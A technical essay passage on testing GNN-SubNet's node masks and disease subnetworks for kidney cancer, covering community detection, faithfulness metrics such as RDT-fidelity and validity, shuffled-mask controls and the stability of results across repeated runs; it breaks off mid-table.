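Repeating the community detection with a uniform mask, which gives every protein a value of 0.5, directly tests how much the real mask affects the grouping. If the subnetworks from the real mask are about as similar to those from a uniform run as two uniform runs are to each other, the mask has contributed little. The uniform run needs repeating because a large network usually has many divisions with almost the same modularity, and the algorithm may return a different one each time.

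The uniform mask cannot test the ranking, since it gives every edge the same weight. For that, the analyst can shuffle the mask:

1. Reassign the real mask values to proteins at random, which keeps the distribution of values and the network but breaks the link between each protein and its value.
2. Recompute the edge weights, find the communities again and record the score of the top one.
3. Repeat this 99 times, and see where the real top score falls among the shuffled ones.

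A meaningless mask would have a 1 in 100 chance of scoring higher than all 99 shuffles. The comparison should use the top community from each shuffle rather than one fixed group, because the real analysis also picks the best of many communities, and the best of many can score high by chance. In the seven-protein network, 8 of the 140 distinct ways of arranging the values put all three 0.9s on one triangle, so even that pattern would appear in about 6 percent of shuffles.

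Simple shuffling can mislead when importance correlates with the number of interactions. In a GIN, a protein with 1,000 interactions sends its measurements to 1,000 others, so scaling it down affects the total more than scaling down a protein with three. The mask may therefore favour such hubs in any disease, and a real mask could beat the shuffled ones just because hubs tend to interact with each other. Shuffling only among proteins with similar numbers of interactions removes this advantage and is probably the better default for a PPI network.

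### Community size and the resolution limit

The user does not choose how many communities there are or how large they become. Modularity sets a lower limit on their size, called the resolution limit, which depends on the network as a whole. Consider two groups with total strengths $S_1$ and $S_2$, joined by a single edge of weight $w$. Merging them changes the modularity by $w/m - S_1 S_2/2m^2$, which is positive whenever

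$$S_1 S_2 < 2mw$$

The right-hand side grows with $m$, so two groups that would stay separate in a small network can merge in a large one. Suppose the kidney network has a million edges of equal weight. Two groups of 38 proteins each would then merge even if every possible interaction were present inside each group and only one edge connected them. Many protein complexes and pathways have fewer than 38 proteins.

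The mask shifts this limit. If the average edge weight is 0.5, equally dense groups merge up to a size of 32 proteins when their edges weigh 0.9, and up to 56 when their edges weigh 0.1. Community detection therefore divides the important parts of the network somewhat more finely, which is useful, but a limit of 32 fully connected proteins is still coarse.

The usual remedy is a resolution parameter, $\gamma$, which multiplies the second term of the gain formula. NetworkX's Louvain function takes it as an argument. Values above 1 give smaller communities, and values below 1 give larger ones. In the seven-protein network, X joins ABC when $\gamma$ is below about 0.66, joins DEF between 0.66 and 1.55, and stays on its own above that. The data don't determine which of these groupings is right. It seems sensible to try several values and trust a subnetwork more if its core proteins stay together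 across them.

Louvain also places every protein in exactly one community, so a protein that takes part in three pathways will appear in only one subnetwork. This is another reason not to treat the boundary of a subnetwork as a biological boundary.

### Ties and the order of the nodes

Many implementations of Louvain visit the nodes in random order. If the algorithm starts with X in the weighted seven-protein example, X first joins C, because X–C is its heaviest edge. C then leaves X to join A and B, and the final result is the same. With equal weights, however, X is tied between the two groups, so where it goes depends on which neighbour the algorithm considers first. X then stays there, since moving would gain nothing.

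Ties like this are likely in a PPI network with a flat mask. Early merges can also be hard to undo, because the second phase treats each community as one node and cannot remove a protein from it. The Leiden algorithm, which NetworkX also offers, reduces this problem by refining the communities before merging them.

Repeating the community detection 20 times on one fixed mask takes little computation compared with learning the mask, and shows how much of the variation between subnetworks comes from community detection alone. An analyst could then keep the division with the highest modularity, or group only proteins that end up together in most of the runs. How to measure agreement between the runs is part of the broader question of how stable the whole procedure is.

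### Ranking the communities

GNN-SubNet selects the community with the highest score in `module_importances` as the candidate disease subnetwork, but its documentation does not define the score. Users can calculate the mean and total edge weight for a few communities and see which matches the score.

The choice between mean and total edge weight matters because they favour communities of different sizes. Suppose one community has 5 proteins and 10 edges of weight 0.8, and another has 60 proteins and 300 edges of weight 0.5. The small one has the higher mean (0.8 against 0.5), and the large one has the higher total (150 against 8). With a flat mask, the total is little more than a count of edges, so the largest and densest community ranks first regardless of the disease. The total would therefore be a poor score here.

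The mean has the opposite bias, because small groups reach extreme averages by chance much more often than large groups do. If mask values have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the average importance of 4 randomly chosen proteins has a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.005 for 400 proteins. A community of 4 with an average of 0.60 is two standard deviations above expectation, while a community of 400 with an average of 0.52 is four above. Ranking by the mean puts the small community first, although the large community's average is much less likely to arise by chance. Dividing each community's excess over the expected average by the standard deviation for its size corrects this. Random groups with similar numbers of interactions would give a more realistic standard deviation than the simple formula.

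Averaging over edges also differs from averaging over proteins. Under the mean rule, the average edge weight in a community is the average importance of its proteins, with each protein counted once for every edge it has inside the community. In DEFX, this gives 0.325, while the plain average over the four proteins is 0.35, because X has only one edge there. A subnetwork can therefore rank first because of one important, well-connected protein. A community with a single protein has no edges and so no average edge weight, and a community of two has an average based on one edge. Setting a minimum size before looking at the results avoids both cases.

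### Finding the communities first and testing them on the model

The ranking so far rests entirely on the node mask. GECo, a method by an Italian group, reverses the order and uses the model to score the communities. Calderaro, Lo Bosco and colleagues (2024), in *The GECo Algorithm for Graph Neural Networks Explanation*, explain one prediction at a time:

1. Run the GNN on the whole graph and note the predicted class.
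2. Divide the graph into communities with a greedy modularity algorithm, using unweighted edges.
3. Run the GNN on each community by itself and record the probability of the class from step 1.
4. Compute the mean (or median) of these probabilities.
5. Keep every community above that threshold. Their nodes together form the explanation.

The tests used six artificial datasets and four datasets of molecules. Each artificial graph was a random network of 25 nodes with a small shape attached, such as a house or a wheel, and the shape determined the class. The later journal version, *GECo* (Amato, Calderaro and colleagues, 2026), reports better results than five other explainers, including GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, on the artificial graphs and on most of the molecule datasets. It also reports that the choice of community algorithm made little difference. The artificial tests probably suit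 the method well, since a shape attached to a random network is already close to being a community.

Patients who share a PPI network also share its communities, so GECo would need to find them only once. Together, the communities contain the same proteins as the full network but fewer edges, so testing all of them for one patient takes about as much computation as one ordinary prediction. Averaging each community's probability over the patients in a class would then give a global ranking without optimising a mask.

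However, cutting a community out of the network can remove what the prediction depends on. In the three-protein network from the first section, A interacts with B and B with C, and the model predicts kidney cancer for a patient with values 0, 2 and 1. This prediction depends on B and C together. If A and B form one community and C another, the total is 0 for both, so neither community supports the prediction by itself. Their probabilities are equal, so neither exceeds the mean and the explanation is empty.

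Community size also causes a problem for GNN-SubNet's default GIN. The GIN's pooling sums over all nodes, so a community of 100 proteins gives a far smaller total than the 4,780-protein networks the model was trained on, and this difference may affect the prediction more than the proteins' values do. Calderaro and colleagues used a GNN that averages over nodes, which avoids much of the problem. For a GIN, it seems better to keep the full network and replace the measurements outside the community with reference values, such as averages over the patients.

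GECo's threshold is the mean probability across communities, so a community can exceed it without having much influence. If three communities have probabilities of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, the first becomes the explanation, although none of them yields a confident prediction. Reporting the probabilities would keep readers from overestimating that community's influence.

The two approaches are easy to combine. An analyst can test each of GNN-SubNet's communities on the trained classifier, with the rest of the network set to reference values, and check whether the highest-scoring community also affects the predictions most.

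In *Ensemble-GNN*, Pfeifer and colleagues train a new GNN on each of GNN-SubNet's communities and combine the models' predictions by vote. When classifying 981 breast cancer patients as luminal A or another subtype, the ensemble of GINs reached a balanced accuracy of 0.86, compared with 0.52 for a single GIN on the full network. This shows that the communities contain measurements that predict the subtype, but it is little evidence about the quality of the mask, which came from the weak single GIN. Pfeifer and colleagues suggest that pooling works better on small graphs than on one with thousands of nodes. If so, communities from a uniform mask might have done as well, which a control experiment could test. With ChebNet, a GNN without global pooling, both the single model and the ensemble reached 0.90, so dividing the network brought no benefit.

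### Using the outcome to find the communities

One can also leave the classifier out and let the patients' outcomes guide the grouping. BioNeuralNet's Correlated Louvain replaces modularity with a mixture:

$$Q_{\text{hybrid}} = k_L\, Q + (1 - k_L)\,\rho$$

The algorithm summarises the measurements in a community by their first principal component, the weighted combination that captures the most variation between patients. It then computes $\rho$ as the absolute correlation between this component and the outcome. The setting $k_L$ determines how much the edges count relative to the outcome. In the seven-protein example, X could now join ABC if adding its measurements strengthened the group's correlation with the disease enough to outweigh the difference in modularity.

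The two parts of the mixture are on very different scales. In the kidney network, a protein has about 420 interactions on average, so moving such a protein into a community can raise the modularity by at most about 0.0004. The same move could change a correlation by 0.05. With $k_L$ at 0.5, the correlation would therefore determine the communities almost entirely, and the edges would matter only if $k_L$ were very close to 1. Anyone who uses the method on a large network should check how the communities change with $k_L$.

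BioNeuralNet's documentation applies an extended version to data from patients with lower-grade glioma, a brain tumour, with survival as the outcome. The network links 700 molecular features by the similarity of their measurements. The method alternates Correlated Louvain with a random-walk search around the most strongly correlated nodes, narrowing the result each round. Cutting a group of 402 features to the 22 presented as the final module raised the correlation with survival only slightly, from 0.306 to 0.336. The documentation states that the method returns the subgraph with the highest correlation, but its table lists groups of 10 and 5 features with higher values (0.349 and 0.357), so the larger module seems to have been chosen for other reasons.

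The search picked these features because they raise the correlation, so the correlation cannot also be evidence that the module is real. Such evidence would have to come from patients the search did not use, or from a comparison with the same search run on shuffled outcomes. GNN-SubNet has a milder form of this problem, because the classifier used to compute its mask was trained on the outcomes.

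Even a module that passes such a test describes the data rather than the classifier. Correlated Louvain would report a group of proteins strongly associated with kidney cancer even if the GNN ignored the group, for instance because it gets the same information elsewhere. This may be an advantage for someone studying disease biology, who also would not need to train a GNN. But if the goal is to find out what a trained GNN depends on, the outcome should influence the communities only through the model.

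## Testing whether the mask is faithful to the model

The subnetworks come from the node mask, so they can describe the classifier only if the mask describes it. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model uses, whether or not the model is right about the disease. The usual way to test it is to change some of a patient's measurements and see whether the prediction changes. If the mask is faithful, changing the measurements of proteins with low mask values should have little effect on the prediction, and changing those of proteins with high mask values should have a large effect.

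### RDT-fidelity

Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021), in *Zorro*, introduced a measure called RDT-fidelity. The letters stand for rate-distortion theory, which studies how far one can compress a message before the receiver can no longer reconstruct it well enough. Here the explanation is the compressed message, and the classifier has to reach its original prediction with random values in place of the rest. For a patient with measurements $X$ and a mask $M$, the altered input mixes real and random values, as Ying and colleagues did for their feature mask:

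$$Y = X \odot M + Z \odot (1 - M)$$

where $Z$ holds random values. RDT-fidelity is the probability that the predicted class stays the same:

$$F(M) = P_Z\big[f(Y) = f(X)\big]$$

At a mask value of 0.7, a protein's input is 70 percent the patient's own value and 30 percent noise. Scores range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Funke and colleagues estimated the probability from 100 random draws per prediction, while Milchi used 10 draws and averaged over patients.

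A mask can score a perfect 1 without being useful. If every mask value is 1, then $Y = X$ and the prediction cannot change. Any mask also scores 1 if the classifier makes the same prediction for every input.

*BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of nine explainers on four types of GNN, may include something close to the second case. On the task of telling enzymes from other proteins, a GNN called APPNP was right only 58 percent of the time, yet every explainer tested on it reached an RDT-fidelity of at least 0.94. A model that nearly always predicts the same class would produce this pattern.

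The realistic minimum is above 0. Rathee and colleagues also scored an empty explanation, which replaces everything with noise. It scored 0.15 to 0.18 on Cora, a set of scientific papers in seven subject classes, and 0.36 to 0.42 on a set with three classes. With two equally common classes, one would expect about 0.5. The simplest gradient-based explanations on these datasets scored no better than the empty one.

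Funke and colleagues prove that an explanation with high RDT-fidelity is also "stable", meaning that the prediction varies little when the noise varies. Most people concerned with reproducibility use the word differently, because a mask can pass this test every time and still differ on every run.

### High scores from flat masks

A mask with the same moderate value for every protein can also score well, although it contains no information about which proteins matter. Suppose a model adds up the standardised values of 4,780 proteins and predicts kidney cancer when the total is positive. Suppose also that each pair of proteins has a correlation of 0.05 across patients. The expected RDT-fidelity then depends on how the analyst draws the noise:

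| Mask value of every protein | Each protein's noise drawn separately | All noise from one other patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 54% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

When the analyst draws each protein's value separately, the high and low values largely cancel out in the total. The total for a real patient varies about 15 times as much because the proteins' values tend to rise and fall together, so even a tenth of the patient's own signal usually outweighs the noise. Copying all the random values from one other patient keeps the correlations between proteins and makes the test much harder to pass.

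Funke and colleagues draw each feature's value separately, and so do Rathee and colleagues if they follow the same algorithm. Milchi and Janczak do not specify their noise distribution. A real GIN is more complicated than a sum, so the percentages don't apply to the kidney data, but they show that a mask with no useful content can score around 0.85.

### Sparsity as a number of proteins

Because keeping everything guarantees a perfect score, a fidelity score needs a measure of how much the mask keeps. Sparsity starts by dividing each mask value by the sum of all of them, so that the results, $p_v$, add up to 1. It then takes their entropy:

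$$H(p) = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

The entropy reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when all $n$ nodes have equal weight. Funke et al. and Rathee et al. report $H$ itself, which is lower for sparser masks. Milchi defines the score as $s = 1 - H(p)/\log n$, which is higher for sparser masks. Janczak gives the formula for $H$ but says that higher is better. If Janczak's scores of around 0.03 were raw entropy, nearly all of a mask's weight would be on one protein, so they are probably on Milchi's scale too. The scores below use Milchi's scale.

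Both forms are easier to interpret when converted to $e^{H} = n^{1-s}$, the number of equally weighted nodes that would have the same entropy. For example, Funke and colleagues report an entropy of 7.27 for GNNExplainer's feature masks on Cora. This is equivalent to about 1,430 equally weighted features, and Cora has 1,433, so GNNExplainer had given every feature practically the same importance. The stricter version of Zorro, the explainer Funke and colleagues propose, had an entropy of 2.69 with a simple GNN, equivalent to about 15 features.

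The conversion needs the size of the network, for which Milchi's thesis gives two inconsistent figures. It describes the kidney network as having about 4,780 proteins, but later mentions a test set "which contains 200 proteins". The larger figure is almost certainly the right one for the scores, because according to the thesis the metrics use the kidney network, which has more than a million interactions, and 200 proteins can have at most 19,900. The second figure may be a slip for 200 patients.

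Milchi's shared mask has a sparsity of 0.043, which means an effective number of about 3,330 out of 4,780 proteins. The same sparsity on a network of 200 proteins would give an effective number of 160. In either case, the mask spreads its importance over most of the network.

This does not quite show that the mask fails to single anything out. Suppose 478 proteins have a mask value of 0.9 and all the others have 0.3. The important tenth is easy to see, but the sparsity is only 0.011 and the effective number of proteins is about 4,360, because thousands of low values add up. Sparsity depends more on how small the low values are than on how large the high values are.

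Sparsity scores cannot be compared between networks of different sizes. A mask that gives 50 proteins equal weight and the rest zero has a sparsity of 0.54 on the kidney network and 0.26 on a network of 200 proteins. Reporting the effective number of proteins alongside the network size avoids this problem.

### Keeping the important proteins or removing them

The other common measures use a hard mask, in which each protein is either important or not. Rajesh and Milchi both treat the top 30 or 50 percent of mask values as important. Let $X_i^{\text{keep}}$ be patient $i$'s measurements with the unimportant proteins set to their average values, and $X_i^{\text{drop}}$ the measurements with the important proteins set to average instead. For $D$ patients, the two validity scores are

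$$\text{Validity}^- = \frac{1}{D}\sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[f(X_i^{\text{keep}}) = f(X_i)\big] \qquad \text{Validity}^+ = \frac{1}{D}\sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[f(X_i^{\text{drop}}) \neq f(X_i)\big]$$

Validity− is the share of predictions that stay the same when only the important proteins keep their values, and is ideally 1. Validity+ is the share that change when the important proteins lose their values.

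Two further scores, fidelity plus and fidelity minus, ask the same questions. They exist in a version for classes and a version for probabilities. If $h$ is the model's probability for the class it originally predicted, the probability versions for one patient are

$$\text{Fidelity}^+ = h(X) - h(X^{\text{drop}}) \qquad \text{Fidelity}^- = h(X) - h(X^{\text{keep}})$$

A good explanation has a high fidelity plus and a low fidelity minus. When the analyst deletes nodes or edges, Rathee and colleagues call these differences "comprehensiveness" and "sufficiency", so a low sufficiency score means the explanation is sufficient. In the class versions, fidelity plus is the share of predictions that change when the explanation is removed, as in Validity+, and fidelity minus is 1 minus Validity−.

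Suppose a patient's predicted probability of kidney cancer is 0.90. It falls to 0.80 with only the important proteins intact and to 0.30 without them, so fidelity minus is 0.10 and fidelity plus is 0.60. The predicted class stays the same in the first test and changes in the second, so this patient counts as 1 in both validity scores.

*Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* redefines fidelity minus as 1 minus the absolute change in probability, so that higher is better for both scores, and combines it with fidelity plus using a harmonic mean. For this patient the two scores are 0.60 and 0.90, and their harmonic mean is 0.72. The harmonic mean is useful here because a low score on one test keeps the combined score low, even if the other score is high. Using absolute changes is less helpful because it ignores their direction. If removing a protein raises the probability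 from 0.6 to 1.0, the protein was evidence against the prediction, but fidelity plus is still 0.4.

### Three descriptions of Validity+

The Delft students describe Validity+ in different ways. Rajesh's description matches the formula above, and Rajesh also wrote the metric code that Milchi and Janczak used.

Milchi's text swaps the two scores, so that Validity+ sets the *unimportant* proteins to average, and treats a low score as good. The numbers fit Rajesh's description better. When Milchi raised the share of important proteins from 30 to 50 percent, Validity+ rose for all three types of mask. This is expected if the test removes the important proteins, because there are more of them to remove. If it removed the unimportant ones, the score should fall, because there are fewer. Milchi's Validity+ figures are therefore probably correct as shares of changed predictions, but her statement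 that lower is better should be reversed, at least up to one half.

Janczak's text agrees with Rajesh's, although the printed formulas differ. Janczak also rescales the score to $1 - 2\,|0.5 - v|$, where $v$ is the original Validity+, so that an original value of 0.5 gets the best score, 1. A rescaled score of 0.58 shows that the original was 0.21 away from 0.5 on average, but not in which direction.

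If every protein that matters has its average value, the model cannot distinguish the patients and assigns them all the same class. The share of changed predictions is then the share of patients who originally had the other class. This is 0.5 if the model split the patients evenly, but it could be 0.4 or 0.6 if it assigned 60 percent of them to one class. Janczak justifies the target of 0.5 by saying that a model without the important proteins has to guess at random, which a trained GNN doesn't do. An analyst can find the right target by running the average patient through the model.

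Validity− has a minimum well above 0 for the same reason. A mask that sets every protein to its average value preserves the prediction for every patient whom the model already puts in the same class as the average patient. That is half of the patients if the predictions are split evenly between the two classes. Scoring each predicted class separately shows this effect.

### The scores on kidney cancer

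Milchi's and Janczak's bachelor's theses and Rajesh's poster come from one 2024 student project and share supervisors and metric code, so they are not independent replications. An error in that code would affect all three.

Milchi trained a GIN and explained it ten times for each kind of mask, and reports these means:

| | Shared mask | Mean of local masks | Median of local masks |
|---|---|---|---|
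| Classifier accuracy | 75.0% | 75.75% | 73.0% |
| RDT-fidelity | 0.856 | 0.861 | 0.837 |
| Sparsity | 0.043 | 0.019 | 0.039 |
| Effective number of proteins | 3,330 | 4,060 | 3,440 |
| Validity−, top 30% / top 50% | 0.736 / 0.854 | 0.815 / 0.873 | 0.808 / 0.834 |
| Validity+, top 30% / top 50% | 0.259 / 0.471 | 0.324 / 0.398 | 0.394 / 0.455 |

Milchi sees the mean's 0.006 advantage over the shared mask as a sign that using every patient can improve fidelity. He reports no standard deviations but notes that most scores varied a lot between runs. Janczak found a standard deviation of 0.10 for the RDT-fidelity of shared masks on GIN. If Milchi's runs varied as much, each average score would have a standard error of about 0.03, five times the difference. Detecting such a small difference reliably would take several thousand runs of each method. The 0.024 gap between the mean and the median could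 also easily be due to chance.

The classifiers also differed. The accuracies in the table show that Milchi did not score the three kinds of mask on one set of trained models, and the ranking by RDT-fidelity is the same as the ranking by accuracy. Three pairs of numbers can line up by chance, but Janczak's results show the same order:

| Mean ± standard deviation | GIN | GCN | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
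| Classifier accuracy | 0.69 ± 0.12 | 0.61 ± 0.09 | 0.87 ± 0.03 |
| RDT-fidelity | 0.88 ± 0.10 | 0.77 ± 0.04 | 0.90 ± 0.10 |
| Validity− | 0.87 ± 0.11 | 0.89 ± 0.07 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Validity+, rescaled | 0.58 ± 0.26 | 0.75 ± 0.13 | 0.74 ± 0.10 |
| Sparsity | 0.034 ± 0.014 | 0.025 ± 0.006 | 0.018 ± 0.006 |
| Effective number of proteins | 3,580 | 3,870 | 4,100 |

With ten runs per model, the difference in RDT-fidelity between GIN and GraphSAGE could easily be chance. GCN scores about three standard errors below GIN, so that difference is probably real. However, it may have more to do with GCN being a weak classifier than with the quality of its masks. If many patients lie close to the decision boundary, a little noise is enough to change their predictions. Rajesh also warns that low model accuracy could bias the scores.

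Janczak recommends GIN for future work because its masks were the sparsest. The difference from GraphSAGE is probably real, but GIN's masks still had 3,580 effective proteins, compared with 4,100 for GraphSAGE, and both are too many for a short list. GraphSAGE's much higher accuracy seems a better reason to choose a model. Janczak also concludes that GNN-SubNet works well across architectures. High RDT-fidelity alone cannot support that conclusion, because flat masks can score highly on any architecture.

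Rajesh's results broadly agree. RDT-fidelity and Validity− are high, sparsity is low, and Validity+ is low with a high standard deviation. Rajesh attributes this variation to large differences between the masks. But each repetition trained a new classifier as well as a new mask, so differences between the classifiers may have caused some of it. Training several masks on one fixed classifier would show how much of the variation comes from the masks alone.

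Milchi's scores at the 50 percent threshold allow a more encouraging comparison, which is missing from the thesis. The important and unimportant groups are the same size there, so they should be about equally influential if the ranking is random. With the shared mask, setting the top half of the proteins to average changed 47 percent of predictions, while doing the same to the bottom half changed 15 percent (1 minus the Validity− of 0.854). The figures are 40 and 13 percent for the mean, and 46 and 17 percent for the median.

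This is the best evidence in the three studies that the masks reflect the model. It holds whichever description of Validity+ is correct. Under Milchi's wording, the figures for the shared mask would be 85 and 47 percent, and the top half would still matter more. Constant classifiers cannot explain the result, because their predictions would not change in either test. But the comparison is between two groups of about 2,390 proteins, so it doesn't show that the top 20 are the right ones. The masks may also have only favoured hubs, the proteins with the most interactions.

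### Random masks and a curve over sizes

None of the three studies reports how a random mask would score, which makes the other numbers hard to judge. The simplest comparison is with shuffled masks, as in the tests of communities. Shuffling keeps the sparsity exactly the same, so any difference in RDT-fidelity must come from which proteins have the high values. With a score of 0.856 for Milchi's shared mask, the choice of proteins would add almost nothing to fidelity if the shuffled versions averaged 0.85, but a lot if they averaged 0.70.

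Every mask should be tested with the same classifier, patients and random draws. Shuffling the mask only among proteins with similar numbers of interactions also shows whether it does better than a list of hubs. The patients should not be ones used to fit the mask, since it may work better on them than on other patients.

Random sets of proteins can preserve most of a model's predictions. In the model that adds up 4,780 correlated proteins, keeping the values of 48 random proteins and setting the rest to average preserves about 82 percent of predictions, and keeping a random 30 percent preserves 97 percent. Milchi's Validity− scores at 30 percent were lower than that, so the real classifiers do not work so simply. Still, we can't judge whether a Validity− of 0.8 is good without knowing what a random 30 percent would have scored.

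A single threshold is also a weak test. Funke and colleagues show how much the choice matters in an experiment with GIN on Cora, where they compared the original soft masks with hard versions that kept only the top half or the top 30 percent:

| RDT-fidelity | Soft mask | Top 50% | Top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Gradient | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

GNNExplainer scored far better than the gradient method on soft masks, but had no advantage when both methods kept the same number of entries. The gradient's soft masks scored about the same as an empty explanation (0.18), perhaps because most of their values were so small that noise replaced nearly everything. Both methods had lower fidelity when they kept 30 percent of the entries instead of 50. Rajesh likewise found that RDT-fidelity fell as the mask became sparser, although that result may come from the synthetic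 30-node graphs instead of the kidney data.

Rathee and colleagues therefore measure comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of nodes and average the results. On the kidney network, these would be about 48, 239, 478, 956 and 2,390 proteins. Their tests on movie reviews, where each graph links nearby words, show why both scores are useful. For one GNN, keeping only the words that GNNExplainer ranked highest lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.56 on average, while removing them raised it by 0.01, so those words were neither sufficient nor necessary. GNNExplainer did much better with GIN, where the probability fell by 0.24 when only the top-ranked words were kept and by 0.32 when they were removed. These results were close to those of the other explainers.

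For a disease subnetwork, plotting the five results is better than averaging them, because two masks can have the same average even if one preserves most predictions with 48 proteins and the other needs a thousand. Adding curves for random proteins and for hubs shows at what size, if any, the mask does better than both.

In a removal test, removing one source of evidence for a patient's prediction may change nothing if there is a second, separate source, whichever baseline is used. Funke and colleagues searched for non-overlapping explanations of the same prediction and found between two and ten for about half of the 300 nodes they studied. A low Validity+ can therefore reflect redundancy in the model rather than an error in the mask, whereas a low Validity− is harder to explain without such an error.

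### Inputs unlike any patient

All these tests run the classifier on artificial patient data. A patient with average values for 70 percent of their proteins, or with values drawn from hundreds of different people, may be unlike anyone in the training data. If the prediction changes, it may have changed because the input is unusual rather than because it lacks information the model needs.

Some published scores suggest that this happens. On the two-class task of recognising enzymes, GNNExplainer with GIN had an RDT-fidelity of 0.23, so the altered inputs got the opposite class more than three-quarters of the time. That is hard to explain by missing information alone. More likely, the noise itself pushed inputs towards one class.

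Janczak's GCN results may contain another example. Some of the trained GCNs made the same prediction for every patient in the validation data, so their RDT-fidelity should have been 1. But if even one of the ten scores were 1, with a mean of 0.77, the standard deviation would be at least about 0.08, and Janczak reports 0.04. Either the constant models were not among those scored, or adding noise changed their predictions even though the predictions did not vary between real patients.

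One reply is to make the altered inputs more realistic. Rathee and colleagues draw noise from the values in the dataset, and say that the altered inputs follow the same distribution as the original data. This is true of each feature separately, but not of combinations of features. Copying all the replacement values from one real patient preserves the relations among the replaced proteins, but not those between replaced and retained proteins.

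Another approach is to retrain the model on the altered data, so that it is no longer tested on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Funke and colleagues ranked Cora's 1,433 features by their total importance across all training nodes, kept only the top ones and trained a new GNN. With ten features chosen by Zorro, the new GNN had an accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.79 with all features. With 100, it lost less than 0.01. Features chosen by GNNExplainer did worse than those chosen by simple gradients, which is unsurprising given how flat GNNExplainer's feature masks were.

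Retraining answers the objection, but it is a weak test of faithfulness because the new model may learn to use proteins that the original ignored. Its accuracy therefore shows what the data contain rather than what the original model used. This is still useful to a disease researcher.

Rathee and colleagues also have a test that doesn't alter the inputs at evaluation. They took nodes that a GNN had misclassified, linked each one to ten nodes of its true class and retrained the model. If the model then classified a node correctly, it had presumably used the added links, so a good explainer should find them. Across 56 nodes in a second citation network, with GIN as the model, GNNExplainer ranked 95 percent of the added links in its top 20. This is a good result for the method, but the added links were strong, artificial evidence in a retrained model, so a mask for a particular patient classifier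 still needs to be tested separately.

Random masks are the most practical way to control for the strangeness of masked inputs. An input with a random half of its proteins replaced is about as strange as one with the bottom half replaced. If the prediction survives much more often when the bottom half is replaced, strangeness cannot be the main reason. Comparing the top and bottom halves in Milchi's data controls for strangeness in the same way.

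### Testing the subnetwork itself

A faithful mask does not guarantee a faithful subnetwork, because the community detection uses the PPI edges as well as the mask. The mask is also spread over some 3,330 proteins, while two of the top-ranked subnetworks that Milchi found most often had 38 and 4 proteins, or 0.8 and 0.1 percent of the network. The mask's RDT-fidelity of 0.856 therefore provides almost no evidence about whether either subnetwork is faithful.

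Janczak avoided some of Rathee and colleagues' measures because deleting nodes would make the PPI network incorrect. Replacing the measurements avoids this problem, since the network stays whole:

1. Take a patient the model assigns to kidney cancer and one it assigns to the comparison group, neither of them used to learn the mask.
2. Copy the second patient's values for the proteins in the subnetwork into the first patient, and record how much the probability of kidney cancer falls.
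3. Do the reverse, copying the first patient's values into the second, and record how much the probability rises.
4. Repeat this for many pairs, and then for 99 random groups of the same size whose proteins are also connected and have similar numbers of interactions.

Changes in probability are more useful here than changes in class, because replacing four proteins out of 4,780 will rarely reverse a prediction. Suppose that replacing a subnetwork lowers the average probability from 0.90 to 0.87. Validity+ may be 0, since every patient could keep the same predicted class. But if none of the 99 random groups lowers the probability by more than 0.005, the model responds more to this subnetwork than to similar ones. An effect of 0.03 also shows that the subnetwork is a small part of what the model uses, which a ranking would not show.

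If replacing the top subnetwork has no effect on the model's predictions, another subnetwork may contain the same information. Replacing the top two or three together tests this. When two subnetworks contain the same information, replacing either one barely changes the predictions, but replacing both changes them substantially. If the joint change is no larger than for random groups, the subnetworks do not explain the model's predictions, however high the mask scored.

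Small differences between subnetworks should be judged against the variation between runs. *Controllable GNN Explanations* does this for its own method by repeating its experiments with several random seeds on a fixed set of graphs, and it treats an advantage as only suggestive unless it is clearly larger than the spread between seeds.

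## Measuring whether the same subnetworks come back

The subnetwork that GNN-SubNet's developers ranked first for kidney cancer contains eight genes: *EGR2*, *HOXA2*, *HOXB13*, *HOXB2*, *MEIS1*, *MEIS2*, *TEAD1* and *TEAD4*. According to Milchi, who ran the package ten more times on the kidney data, that ranking came from one run, and the group never came first in the new runs. A faithful mask is of limited use to a disease researcher if the next run highlights different proteins, so the procedure also needs a stability test that measures how similar the masks and subnetworks are when an analyst repeats the procedure or changes its inputs slightly.

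### Thirty repetitions on the kidney data

In each repetition, Milchi trained a GIN, ran the explainer ten times, split the network into communities and recorded the top one. Milchi did ten repetitions each with GNN-SubNet's shared mask, the mean of local masks and the median of local masks.

The published group ranked first once with the mean and once with the median. Across all three methods, the most common result was a group of 38 proteins that includes NOP14, NOP58 and BMS1, though Milchi doesn't say how often it appeared. GNN-SubNet and the mean both returned a group of four proteins, MGAT3, MGAT4B, MGAT5 and MGAT5B. These three groups have no proteins in common. Milchi presents them as three of the most frequent results. If two appearances in thirty repetitions were enough to qualify, most of the other top subnetworks probably appeared only once or twice.

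One success in ten is not evidence that the aggregated masks recover the published group better than the shared mask does. If every method had a 10 percent chance of ranking the group first in each run, a method would have no successes in ten runs 35 percent of the time and one success 39 percent of the time. Zero successes is even compatible with a true rate of about 25 percent. Counting only exact matches is also strict, because a run fails if it returns seven of the eight genes or finds all eight but ranks them second.

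Rajesh reports different subclusters each time the model was trained and explained. This observation may come from the synthetic 30-node graphs rather than the kidney data. That would be more worrying, because a small artificial network should be the easier case.

### Where the variation comes from

Randomness can enter the procedure at five points:

- **Patients.** Another hospital, or another random split of the same dataset, would supply different patients for training.
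- **GNN training.** The classifier starts from random weights and usually sees the patients in random order.
- **Initial mask.** Every protein starts with a random mask logit.
- **Graphs drawn.** The explainer fits the mask to random samples of patients.
- **Community detection.** The algorithm may visit the proteins in random order.

Milchi attributes the different results to the initial mask, which is plausible, but each repetition also seems to have trained a new classifier, which is at least as likely a cause. Janczak's GINs varied so much in accuracy that two of them may well depend on different proteins. Each of Milchi's repetitions also combined ten explainer runs. If the package averages them, much of the effect of the initial masks should already have cancelled out.

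Whether variation from training counts as an error depends on what the explanation is for. If the aim is to audit one particular classifier, a different explanation after retraining is expected, because the retrained classifier is a different model. But a researcher studying kidney cancer wants to find proteins that matter to any good classifier, so results that change with retraining are unreliable for them.

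### Changing one thing at a time

To find the cause, an analyst can choose one complete run as a reference and repeat it with a single change:

| What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything |
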